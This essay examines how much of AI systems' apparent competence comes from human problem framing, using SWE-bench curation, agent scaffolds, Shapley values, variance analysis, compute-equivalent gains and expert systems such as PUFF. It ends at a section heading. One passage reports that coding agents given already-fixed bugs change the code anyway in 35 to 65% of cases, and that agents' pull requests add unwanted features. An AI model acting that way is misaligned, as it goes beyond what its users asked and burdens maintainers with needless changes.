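# Measuring how much AI competence depends on human problem framing

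## What people supply when they frame a problem for an AI system

Problem framing is the work of deciding which problem to solve, what form to put it in, what tools to use and how to test for success. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays chess or repairs a piece of software, people have usually picked the task, put it into a usable form, built the software around the system and defined what counts as success. The system gets the credit for the result, and often deserves a good part of it, but the result alone does not show whether the system could have framed the problem itself.

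Framing differs between kinds of AI. An expert system, a type of program prominent in the 1970s and 1980s, applies explicit rules that its builders wrote down after questioning human specialists. A present-day model is a learned function that takes in text or images and produces an output, usually text. An agent is a model working in a loop, where it takes an action, receives feedback and acts again. The software that runs this loop and supplies the prompts, tools, memory and retries is called a scaffold, or harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, as harnesses. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are collections of problems with a way of marking the answers. A reward is a signal of how well a system has done, usually used in training.

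### Five human contributions

Problem selection is choosing which problem a system gets. Representation is the form the problem takes, such as its variables, notation, data structures or wording. Scaffolding is building the software around the model. Reward design is writing the signal or test that defines success, in training or in search. A fifth contribution, choosing which outputs to keep and report, is easy to miss because it comes after the solving. If a program generates a hundred conjectures and a mathematician publishes only the three good ones, readers credit the program with the mathematician's judgment.

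Much of the work of framing a problem is turning an open situation into what Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, called a well-structured problem. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives Simon's conditions: a definite test for a proposed solution, a space of possible states from the start to the goal, and a set of permitted moves. Chess meets these conditions once somebody has recast it as a search through a tree of moves and countermoves, but climate change doesn't, because it is still undecided whether to treat it as a problem of cutting emissions, removing carbon from the air or building flood barriers.

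Roitblat, a sceptic about general AI, lists what humans and machines each contribute when current models solve problems. On this list, humans contribute seventeen items, from the training data and the number of network layers to the prompt and the selection of problems, while the machine contributes only the adjustment of the network's parameters during training. KMWorld's *Picked up from the podium* records a similar remark by Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, that machine learning is "99 percent human work". Such lists and slogans don't measure much, though. Counting items gives the number of layers the same weight as the choice of problem, and the machine's single item could cover most of the difficulty. Several of the seventeen items also concern building the solver, which people do once, and have little to do with framing any particular problem.

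Roitblat's better evidence is a single 2024 study, in which Goh and colleagues compared a model's "standalone" diagnoses with those of two groups of doctors, one of which could consult a model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the standalone model, while the doctors wrote theirs in minutes. On Roitblat's reading, the study compared a good prompt with hasty ones, and the people who wrote the good prompt were left out of the account.

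### The mutilated checkerboard

An old puzzle shows how much the representation of a problem can matter. Cutting two diagonally opposite corners off an 8×8 checkerboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two adjacent squares, so 31 dominoes have the right total area. The puzzle is whether they can cover the board.

The obvious approach is to try domino placements. Roitblat notes that an intact board has over 12 million complete tilings, which suggests how much work a person would face by hand on the cut board. A fast computer could get through the 8×8 case, but it would have to start again on a larger board.

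Opposite corners of the board have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement of dominoes can cover the cut board exactly.

A person noticed the colours well before any program faced the puzzle. The philosopher Max Black posed it in 1946 and included a hint at the colouring argument. The computer scientist John McCarthy later offered it as a challenge to people who wrote theorem-proving programs. McCarthy (1964) stated the colour argument near the start of *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, then wrote the puzzle in formal logic without it. His logical sentences have no symbol for colour, only symbols for the order of the rows and columns and for five conditions a square can be in: sharing a domino with the neighbour to the right, above, to the left or below, or lying uncovered. A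 program would have to come up with colour, or something equivalent, on its own to reach the short proof. McCarthy conjectured that this would be very hard for proof programs.

Mathematicians have since shown that he was right for resolution, one standard method of proof. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes the usual encoding for a board of n×n squares. Each border between two neighbouring squares gets a true-or-false variable, which is true when a domino lies across it, and each square must share a domino with exactly one neighbour. Any resolution proof that these conditions are contradictory must be exponentially long. Yet the same puzzle has short proofs if the prover may define extra variables, and a computer can settle it quickly if somebody restates it as pairing black squares with white ones.

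Kaplan and Simon (1990), whom Roitblat quotes, compare this kind of problem to looking for a diamond in a huge dark room, where it may be better to stop groping and look for the light switch. McCarthy had in effect withheld the better representation to see what the programs would do without it. The checkerboard is an extreme case, since a better representation usually yields a smaller gain than a one-line proof. It is also a poor test for a current model, because the answer appears many times in the training text.

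### One software bug, from report to repair

SymPy is a free Python library for algebra. One of its functions, kernS, reads a formula typed as text. A user found that it crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1) and reported the input and the error message. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task for a coding agent, which has to change SymPy's code so that the function works. Few real software tasks are cleaner, yet people were involved in every stage of this one.

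Users made the first selection of problems for SWE-bench by reporting bugs they ran into, and project maintainers made the next by accepting repairs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, then collected about 90,000 pull requests (code changes submitted for maintainers' approval) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and came with a test that failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of these, discarded 68.3%, and ended up with a set of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. The remaining issues are clearly written and have well-defined solutions. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that this is not what most engineers face from day to day.

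Without this sifting, an agent would face a codebase averaging 438,000 lines and many reports, some of them out of date. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested part of this problem by giving agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of cases. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, correctly held back 60.5% of the time by default. Telling it to reproduce the bug first lowered this to 47.5%, but adding that it could abstain if there was nothing to fix raised it to 88.5%. Extra reasoning effort made no significant difference. However, when an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug properly, agents told they could abstain wrongly left the code alone more often.

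So people had been deciding for the agents whether there was a problem at all. Agents show the same weakness outside the laboratory. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) lists duplicated work and unwanted features among the reasons their pull requests fail.

Software has begun to do some of the sifting. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that cut 29.5 million pull requests to about 33,000 candidates. The pipeline also generated problem descriptions for additional tasks that had no bug report. People still designed the filters and the prompt, and the researchers have less confidence in the tasks with generated descriptions.

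For the SymPy bug, the user did most of the work of representing the problem. The bug report reduces the fault to one line of input that anyone can run, and the benchmark's builders added a copy of the code from just before the repair. Other reports are much less helpful. Developers whom OpenAI recruited flagged 38.3% of the screened tasks as underspecified. In an early experiment, Claude 2, a 2023 model, did better when the problem was narrowed for it. It solved 1.96% of the full benchmark when a search program picked the files for it to read, 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues supplied the files that the human repair had changed, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the changed lines and the code around them. These scores are long out of date, but finding the right place in the code is still part of solving the problem, and whoever does it deserves part of the credit.

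People also supply the scaffold. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) explains that without an agent loop, the system answers once and stops. It could propose a repair for kernS but couldn't run the failing input, look at the error and try again. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built a scaffold for this kind of task, with search commands that return at most 50 results, a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors, and a history that shrinks older output to single lines. They reached this design by watching where agents went wrong and adjusting it. On a 300-task subset, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of tasks with this scaffold, 11.0% with an ordinary command line, and 2.67% when it had to answer in one go from files that a search program had picked.

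Tests determine whether the agent's change counts as a fix. For kernS, the deciding test is a single line that checks whether the function returns the right formula for the input in the report. It came with the original human repair, and the agent never sees it. Other tests check that the change has broken nothing else. Without tests, the agent, or whoever was training it, would need another way to decide what "fixed" means.

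That would be easy with kernS. In another task, from the scikit-learn library, the test passes only if a warning uses the exact words that contributors settled on in a discussion the agent can't see, so a sensible repair fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or descriptions. Human decisions about what counts as success can therefore make a system look worse than it is. The same page also reports that models could reproduce some of the human repairs from their training data, which can make them look better than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. These problems arise partly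 because people wrote the issues and tests for one another, often during long discussions, and not as self-contained exercises.

Maintainers decide whether to keep a repair that passes its tests, and a benchmark score leaves out this contribution. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them the source. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency. (They accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had adopted.) Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug. METR does not read this as a hard limit on ability, since the agents could not revise their work after comments, and the newest model in the study dates from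 2025.

Without a maintainer's veto, all of those changes would go into the software. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 accepted pull requests from agents and found that even these had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix that human ones had. But the same agent made 69.6% of those fixes, so people did not make most of them. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers altogether. Some scaffolds already generate several attempts and pick one, as Brand and Denain note, which moves a little of the choosing from people to software.

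Cases like this raise two questions. The first is how much the human contributed to a given success, and whether that can be measured, for example by removing one contribution and seeing how far performance falls. The second is whether the human contribution, if it is shrinking, is a warning that much more capable AI is near or only a sign that the tools have improved.

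## Ways to measure the human share of a result

Engineers can measure what a contribution was worth by removing it, which they call an ablation. Ablations work well enough for one contribution at a time, but using them to divide the credit for a success causes problems, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a team has a set of problems, a model, and a human-made framing with clear problem statements, tools and tests. The team tries the problems with both the model and the framing, with only one of them, and with neither. When it leaves out the model, it uses a trivial solver instead, such as a script that guesses among a few standard answers.

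| Solve rate | Without the framing | With the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial solver | 0 | 0.05 |
| Model | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Removing the framing lowers the solve rate from 0.70 to 0.10, a loss of 0.60. Removing the model lowers it to 0.05, a loss of 0.65. The two losses add up to 1.25, more than the original 0.70, because they count the interaction twice. The interaction is the part of the result that appears only when the model and the framing are both present. Adding up the gains from a baseline with neither leaves it out. The framing alone adds 0.05 and the model alone adds 0.10, so the interaction is the remaining 0.55.

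Researchers have proposed many other measures. They measure different things, and people often quote one as if it were another.

| Measure | Formula | What it tells you |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | full score − score without the part | What the present system would lose without the part |
| Shapley value | average gain from adding the part, over every order of adding the parts | One way to divide the whole score, given certain fairness rules |
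| Variance share | variance that goes with a factor ÷ total variance | How far existing systems differ because of that factor |
| Information supplied | information that input and output share ÷ information in the output | How much of the output's wording the human input accounts for |
| Human effort | hours or interventions ÷ successes | What a success costs in human work |
| Equivalent model progress | training compute needed without the help ÷ training compute used with it | How much stronger a model would have to be to do without the help |
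| Residual | result − what standard AI tools can reproduce | What still needed a person on a given date |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | skill × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience) | How well a system turns what it starts with and learns into skill |

### Ablation and the Shapley value

The measured effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing part. The SWE-agent scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 7 percentage points compared with an ordinary command line, and by about 15 compared with answering in one go. Framing is even harder to remove cleanly, because no version of a problem is obviously unframed. Even a rambling bug report frames the problem to some degree. The 0.10 in the example would therefore depend on what the team gave the model in place of the good framing.

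The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the usual way to make the shares add up. Each part's value is the improvement it makes when it is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the parts. If the framing comes first, it adds 0.05 and the model then adds 0.65. If the model comes first, it adds 0.10 and the framing then adds 0.60. The framing's value is the average of 0.05 and 0.60, or 0.325, and the model's is the average of 0.10 and 0.65, or 0.375. These add up to 0.70, so by this measure the human share is about 46% and the model's is about 54%.

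For n parts, the general formula, as *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives it, is

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the score that a set of parts S achieves, s is the number of parts in S, and the sum runs over every set without part i. This is the only division that satisfies four rules, which *AgentSHAP* (2025) lists in applying the method to an agent's tools. The values must add up to the whole, equal contributors must get equal values, a part that never changes anything must get zero, and when two scoring schemes are added together, their values must add too.

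That uniqueness depends on the Shapley value's rules, which treat the two sides alike. In the example, each side therefore gets half of the 0.55 of interaction. The four solve rates don't show that half of it came from the humans, and they would be just as consistent with giving the humans all of it or none. When Douglas Lenat credited a tournament win 60/40 to himself and his program Eurisko, he added that neither could have won alone, which would make the Shapley split 50/50.

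In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the biologist Richard Lewontin imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But if one man only prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin says it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. The wall needs both, and there is no fact about what percentage of it is due to the mortar.

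In some systems, the contributions nearly add up, as they do with the two bricklayers. *SAVOIR* (2026) describes a method for training models to hold conversations that pursue a goal, with two changes to how the training signal credits each remark. One change alone raised the goal score by 3.1%, the other by 4.2%, and both together by 7.5%. The interaction between them accounts for only 0.2 percentage points, so almost any method of dividing the credit gives nearly the same answer. An experiment can therefore check whether a percentage share is meaningful, provided it tests every combination of the parts. Published ablations often omit the combination with neither part, which is needed to calculate the interaction.

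The Shapley value also depends on how finely one divides the contributions, a weakness that matters a good deal for human framing. Suppose the framing in the example has two parts, a problem statement and a test, and neither is any use without the other. The solve rates don't change. The model can now be added first, second or third, raising the solve rate by 0.10, 0.10 or 0.65, so its average contribution falls from 0.375 to 0.283. The two human parts together get 0.417, and the human share rises from 46% to 60% only because the framing is counted as two parts instead of one. Dividing the model into parts could lower the human share again. Roitblat's list of seventeen human contributions and one machine contribution would therefore be a very bad starting point for this calculation.

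Shares can also be negative. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports tests of all 32 combinations of five components that people add to agents: tools, structured reasoning, reflection on earlier attempts, memory and planning. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, tools had a Shapley value of +0.177 and planning had −0.029, so adding planning made a small model worse on average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the five values add up to the full system's score of 0.24, but tools, reasoning and reflection scored 0.43 without the other two components. These figures are rough because there were only 100 questions, but the gap is large. Since the Shapley values divide up the full system's score, an engineer deciding what to remove would do better to compare the 32 scores directly.

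Finally, somebody has to choose what v measures. *AgentSHAP* uses how closely the agent's answer with some of the tools matches its answer with all of them. A tool that reliably leads the agent to a wrong answer would then get plenty of credit. Solve rate is a better choice here, though it also reflects every human decision that went into the test.

### Variance shares

Running every combination takes a lot of compute, and other people's systems often can't be rerun with parts removed. An easier approach is to collect results from many teams and see which differences between them correlate with score. The analysis might find, for example, that the choice of model accounts for 40% of the variance in score and the scaffold for 20%. Several such figures exist for scaffolds.

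Lewontin wrote his paper against the same procedure in genetics, where researchers were dividing the variation in human traits between genes and environment. In its terms, adapted to AI, each team's score breaks down as

score − overall mean = (model's mean − overall mean) + (framing's mean − overall mean) + interaction + error

The variance share of framing is the variance of the second bracket divided by the total variance. This is well defined, but it depends on which teams are in the sample. With four teams, one for each of the four solve rates in the example, framing accounts for 33% of the variance, the model for 44% and the interaction for 23%. If every team then adopts the good framing but half of them still use the trivial solver, the scores are 0.70 and 0.05, the model accounts for all of the variance, and the share of framing is zero. Yet if one of the teams with the model dropped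 the good framing, its solve rate would still fall from 0.70 to 0.10.

A factor can account for none of the variance in a result either because it has no effect or because everyone has it. Lewontin points out that genetic variance for a trait may be tiny because genes hardly affect the trait, or because everyone in the population carries the same important genes. Analysis of variance cannot distinguish these cases. This is a serious problem for measuring human framing, because good framing spreads. Benchmarks give every team the same cleaned-up problems and the same tests, which removes most of the human contribution from the comparison.

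Giving all teams the same framing can increase the variation among them. In the example, the variance among the four teams rises from about 0.080 to about 0.106 when everyone uses the good framing, because good framing makes the difference between a model and a guessing script much larger. Lewontin also shows that people are wrong when they assume, as they tend to, that the variance share of framing is the amount of variation that would disappear if all teams used the same framing.

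Lewontin wanted to replace the variance analysis with a norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The equivalent here is the table of four solve rates, extended to more models and framings. Variance shares describe causes only where the effects add, so that a framing helps every model by the same amount. For other cases, Lewontin told his colleagues to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

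That criticism is too harsh for AI, because a variance share helps somebody choosing between this year's models and scaffolds see which choice matters more among the options on sale. But it can't show what would happen without human involvement. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, argues that Lewontin's own examples blur the distinction between an effect and a measurable factor, and so hide how hard it is to get from one to the other. Framing has the same problem, because even a sound finding that it matters would not show whether the wording, the tools or the tests were responsible.

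### Information supplied

A quite different idea is to look at the output and work out how much of its content came from the person. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, do this with information theory, where the information in a message is a measure of how surprising it is. If a model would produce a text y with probability p(y), the text's self-information is

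I(y) = −log p(y)

Once the model has the human input x, the text becomes less surprising, and what remains is I(y given x) = −log p(y given x). The difference between the two is the mutual information, I(x; y), which is the part of the surprise that the human input accounts for. The human contribution is the ratio

φ = I(x; y) / I(y) = [I(y) − I(y given x)] / I(y)

Suppose a model would write a certain paragraph with probability 1 in 2^100 unprompted, and 1 in 2^40 with a person's instructions. Using logarithms to base 2, the paragraph holds 100 bits of information without the instructions and 40 bits with them. The person therefore supplied 60 of the 100 bits, so the human contribution is 60%.

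Xie and colleagues also tried the measure on real conversations. A user who pasted in a story and asked for it in the second person scored 92.9%, while one who asked for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse scored 16.1%. Both scores seem about right. The score falls when the model writes at greater length from the same title, and when a higher temperature setting makes its choice of words more random. Human annotators, shown pairs of cases and asked which had more human input, agreed with the measure 97.4% of the time. However, the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.1, so the annotators did not judge cases with closer scores.

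This measure is a sensible start for judging who wrote a text, but it is nearly useless for judging who solved a problem, because counting bits doesn't measure difficulty. In the checkerboard puzzle, the hint "colour the squares" is four syllables long and leaves hardly anything to do. A person who pastes in forty pages of background that the model then copies out has supplied far more bits and may have contributed nothing to the solution. Picking the one good conjecture out of 1,024 counts as at most 10 bits, however much expertise it needs. The hidden test that decides whether a software repair counts contributes zero bits because it never enters the prompt. Xie and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They limit their claim to informational contribution, leave the effectiveness of prompts to later work, and warn that selecting and editing outputs can be a significant creative input.

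They also offer a version for texts whose history nobody knows. It estimates the smallest human contribution that would make the text plausible as a model's output:

φ(min) = [I(y) + N log τ] / I(y)

N is the number of tokens (the words or word fragments that a model works with), and τ is a threshold for how predictable each token should be on average, set at 0.65 for one model. Since log τ is negative, the formula subtracts a fixed amount of surprise per token and counts the rest as the human contribution. This is fine for spotting text that a model would be unlikely to write, but it has little to do with merit, since a string of random letters would count as almost wholly human.

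These measures all assume that the person came up with the input they gave the model. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that AI systems now influence goals and constraints through their suggestions and clarifying questions, so nobody can separate the two contributions by looking at the output. For example, a person may type in a well-framed problem that a model proposed earlier.

### Hours, interventions and decisions

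Counting human work is less elegant and often more useful. The simplest figure is the number of hours people spent, divided by the number of problems solved. The hours must include those spent on problems that the system failed to solve, or the figure will flatter it. They also have to include the work that people did once for all the problems:

hours per success = (one-off hours + hours per problem × problems attempted) / problems solved

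Suppose a team spends 200 hours on a scaffold and six minutes stating each problem. If it attempts 1,000 problems and solves 700, each success takes about 0.43 human hours. If it attempts 10 and solves 7, each takes almost 29, even though the model and the framing are the same. An ablation can't show this difference. Heavy framing starts to look like ordinary tool-building when it serves thousands of problems, but like people doing the work themselves when it produces a single success.

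Hardly anyone publishes figures on the human share of a result. One of the few available estimates concerns a 2023 method for training a model to check mathematical reasoning one step at a time, for which people labelled 800,000 steps by hand. In a footnote, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the labelling took over 1,100 hours, assuming five seconds a label. The extra computing was only about 0.001% of what the original training had used. The paper leaves human labour out of its main cost figures, and anyone who looked only at computing costs would think the improvement was almost free.

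Hours worked are a flawed measure of human contribution. A decisive hint can take a minute, a week of work on a prompt may make no difference, and an hour of a leading mathematician's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a student's. Counting interventions, the times a person stepped in, avoids some of these problems, but it counts "please continue" the same as "try induction on the number of edges". Mathematicians have begun to sort results by how autonomously the AI worked, which is a coarse way of grading the interventions.

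One way to measure the human share of a result is to measure post-editing, the work people do to repair a machine's draft. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a paper on describing films for blind audiences, notes that machine translation research already has many methods for this. The paper also argues for counting changes to timing and voice as well as to text. Post-editing measures miss most framing, which happens before the machine produces its draft.

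*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring framing itself. Its method, COTRACE, breaks the goal of a conversation into checkable requirements and traces each one to whoever introduced or influenced it. In 638 logs of real work with AI, the models did 11 to 26% of the goal-shaping, and they contributed much more to concrete, low-level requirements than to the overall aim. People also judged their own part poorly. Seeing the analysis changed participants' ratings of who had contributed what by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale, which is a good reason to be wary of credit that people assign from memory. However, COTRACE counts decisions without measuring their value, so a person who supplied 80% of the requirements may have supplied only ones that any model would have guessed.

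### Equivalent model progress

People could also measure how much better a model would have to be to get the same result without human framing. Davidson and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2023. They studied what they called post-training enhancements, which are improvements that developers add after a model's initial training. Many of these are forms of human framing, such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and methods for choosing among several answers.

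To calculate the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement, researchers first measure the scores of a model trained with compute C, with and without the enhancement. They then estimate the compute C′ that developers would need to train an unenhanced model to the enhanced score. The gain is C′ divided by C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as multiplying the training compute by five would.

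Most of the surveyed enhancements had gains above 5, and some above 20. In one, a model wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and a second model picked the best. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that didn't use it and had taken about 26 times as much computing to train. The gain was therefore at least 26, but the method multiplied the running cost by about 200.

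Davidson and colleagues give several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. They ran no experiments of their own and often had only two data points. For one agent scaffold, a tenfold increase in training compute had raised benchmark scores by 15 points, while the scaffold had raised them by 39 over an earlier agent design. If every tenfold increase adds 15 points, the scaffold's gain matches that from multiplying compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. The same kind of calculation equated extra training on well-prepared mathematical texts with 5 times the compute on an easy benchmark and 1,700 times on a hard one. Adding a vote among many answers raised the second figure to 1,200,000. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high.

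The calculation breaks down because the answer depends on how quickly models improve without help. In the earlier example, the framing lifts the solve rate from 0.10 to 0.70. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.30 to the unframed solve rate, the framing is equivalent to 100 times the compute. If each adds only 0.15, the same human work is equivalent to 10,000 times the compute. If more training does not help, the gain is infinite or, more accurately, meaningless. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about agents that run code or browse the web, because no bare model can do those things at any size.

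If enhancements did not interact, their gains would multiply, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain usually falls well short of the product. They tabulate the solve rate of AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, as its developers added six techniques one after another. The rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, with most of the improvement coming at the fourth step. Because the table covers only one of 720 possible orders, it doesn't show whether the fourth technique would have helped as much if it had been added first.

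Still, this is the only measure in the table that helps estimate how long the human contribution will be needed. If a framing improves results as much as ten times the training compute would, ordinary progress may soon make it unnecessary. But Davidson and colleagues point out that larger models often gain more from enhancements than smaller ones, so a framing can help more as models improve. Training compute is also a less natural unit than it was in 2023, because developers now have other ways to make a model stronger. A simpler version would be to identify the first later model that reaches 0.70 without the framing.

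### Subtracting what AI can do alone

Mathematicians have to decide what a human author deserves credit for. In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo of Renmin University of China argues that evaluators should subtract every component of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand, and treat the remainder as the human contribution. He expects the remainder to include the choice of problem, the key observation or the new way of putting the question, any new concepts, the shape of the theory and responsibility for the result.

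The rule is practical because evaluators hold every paper to the same baseline, so they don't need to know who used AI. They can't reliably detect that from prose style anyway. The rule also addresses whether the human part was necessary, which measuring hours or bits of text does not.

In the worked example, the residual is 0.70 minus the 0.10 that the model achieves alone, or 0.60. This equals the ablation result, so Guo's rule credits the whole interaction to the humans. That may be fair for judging people, who want to know what they added to the tools everybody has, but it would be a strange way to judge the tools.

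The answer also changes with every new model. If next year's model solves 0.50 of the problems without the framing, the residual drops to 0.20, even though the human work is the same. In *Rethinking Publication*, Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026) propose grading papers A if an automated research pipeline could have produced them, B if people had to direct it at identifiable stages, and C if formulating the problem itself was beyond any current pipeline. Reviewers would judge each paper against what pipelines could do at the date of submission and never revise the grade. To keep that baseline accurate, journals would regularly run the best pipelines on agreed problems and publish the top results. So far, Lu and colleagues have only tried the scheme on paper, on two sample cases.

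Fixing the date protects credit already given, but it does not make grades from different years comparable. An idea graded C in May may be graded A by December. This is more useful than harmful for tracking AI, because if the same contribution keeps moving from C towards A, the grades record what people no longer need to supply. The test is hard to run fairly, however. A tool given the finished theorem may find a proof easily, even if no one would have thought to ask for that theorem without the author. Unless evaluators start the tool from the situation the author started from, they will subtract the problem formulation from the author's credit without testing whether the tool could have supplied it. Guo assumes from the outset that, with present tools, the human chooses the problem; his method does not establish this.

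### Skill that developers paid for

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) discounts the machine's skill for what its developers put in, whereas Guo discounts the human's work for what the machine could do. Chollet argues that developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a known task, either by building in knowledge about it or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but when the public got to try it, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days. In the extreme case, an engineer works out the answer to a puzzle and writes it into a program, and Chollet attributes all the intelligence involved to the engineer.

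He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the contribution to the measure has roughly the form

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it gets in training. Generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from what the training prepared the system for. Chollet defines priors by the length of computer programs. If H(solution) is the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough, and H(solution given system) is the length of the shortest program that produces this solution with the untrained system as a starting point, then

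priors = [H(solution) − H(solution given system)] / H(solution)

Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already has the system needs only 200 more bits to write it. The system's priors are 0.8, meaning its developers supplied 80% of the solution before it learned anything. Adding 0.1 for experience makes the denominator of its score 0.9. A second system with priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.2 has a denominator of 0.4, so it scores more than twice as high if it reaches the same skill on an equally difficult test.

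No one can compute these quantities exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Deciding what counts as a prior is also hard. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) asks how to weigh inborn structure against learned knowledge when comparing two agents, given that an agent with no structure could hardly learn anything. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence is just efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that this efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

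Chollet created a benchmark, ARC, made of small visual puzzles that should require only the basic knowledge all people share. Guo cites figures from the summer of 2026 for its successors. Selected leading systems scored about 90 to 93% on ARC-AGI-2, where people average about 66%. On ARC-AGI-3, which is interactive, the same class of systems scored only 8 to 30 on a scale where the human baseline is 100. Guo takes the contrast as a warning against inferring general ability from a high score on a fixed test.

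Many people will reply that the human share doesn't matter to users, who care whether the result works. As Lu and colleagues put it, "A cancer treatment that works, works". The mathematician András Juhász makes a similar argument about proofs in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), saying that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. Chollet concedes that performance on a fixed task is a perfectly good measure of success if the task as specified is all that anyone wants done.

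The reply is right about results that people already have, but it is a much weaker guide to the next result. A hospital that will always get its cases in the same prepared form can rely on the 0.70 in the example and ignore where it came from. Someone with a new kind of problem that nobody has yet put into a usable form should expect something closer to 0.10, or budget for people to do the framing.

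## Expert systems: chosen problems and hand-entered knowledge

Expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s required a great deal of human work, from choosing the task to correcting the rules for as long as the system was in use. Some organisations recorded how long this work took, so it is possible to estimate the human contribution in hours.

### From interviews to rules

PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, is a good example because it was small. A patient breathed into a tube, an instrument measured volumes and flow rates, and PUFF printed a diagnosis in the form physicians expected. According to Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, all of PUFF's knowledge about lung disease was in 55 if-then rules. Under one rule, there is strong evidence of emphysema (0.9 on a scale where 1 is certain) if four conditions hold: the patient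 has at least mild airway obstruction, the transfer of gas to the blood has at least a mild defect, total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted value, and the share of air left after breathing out is at least 10 points above the prediction.

PUFF's inference engine, the part of the program that applied the rules, used a procedure that was not specific to lungs. It worked backwards from the question. To find the type of disease, it looked up the rules that draw conclusions about type and checked their conditions. If a condition depended on something still unknown, such as how severe the obstruction was, it looked up the rules about severity, and so on until it reached the measurements. When no rule supplied an answer, it asked the user.

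People had to supply the rules, a job Feigenbaum named knowledge engineering. PUFF's knowledge engineers chose 100 past cases that covered the range of lung diseases and worked through them with one specialist. When the rules gave a wrong diagnosis, the specialist could see what was missing, and the engineers added or changed a rule. No textbook contained these rules. Feigenbaum thought an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", so somebody else has to draw the knowledge out, one case at a time.

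This work was slow and tedious, and Weitz (1990), in *Managing Expert Systems*, notes that people in the field called it the "knowledge engineering bottleneck". The engineer also did much more than write down what the expert said. Bennett and Engelmore (1981), in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, describe sessions in which the engineer pretended to be the program, asking the expert for a rule, applying it by hand, and asking for the next fact the rule needed. They warn that without a clear goal and an outline of the reasoning, an expert typically produces "a confused and unusable web of facts".

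Xerox's Pride, a program that helped engineers design the paper paths inside copiers, needed even more preparation. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that its builders wrote over 20 closely typed pages of design knowledge, with more than 100 pages of appendices, before anyone wrote code. The builders then solved new design problems by following the document exactly, which exposed steps the experts had been taking but had not mentioned. People had therefore largely finished formulating the problem before the program existed.

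### MYCIN without its medical rules

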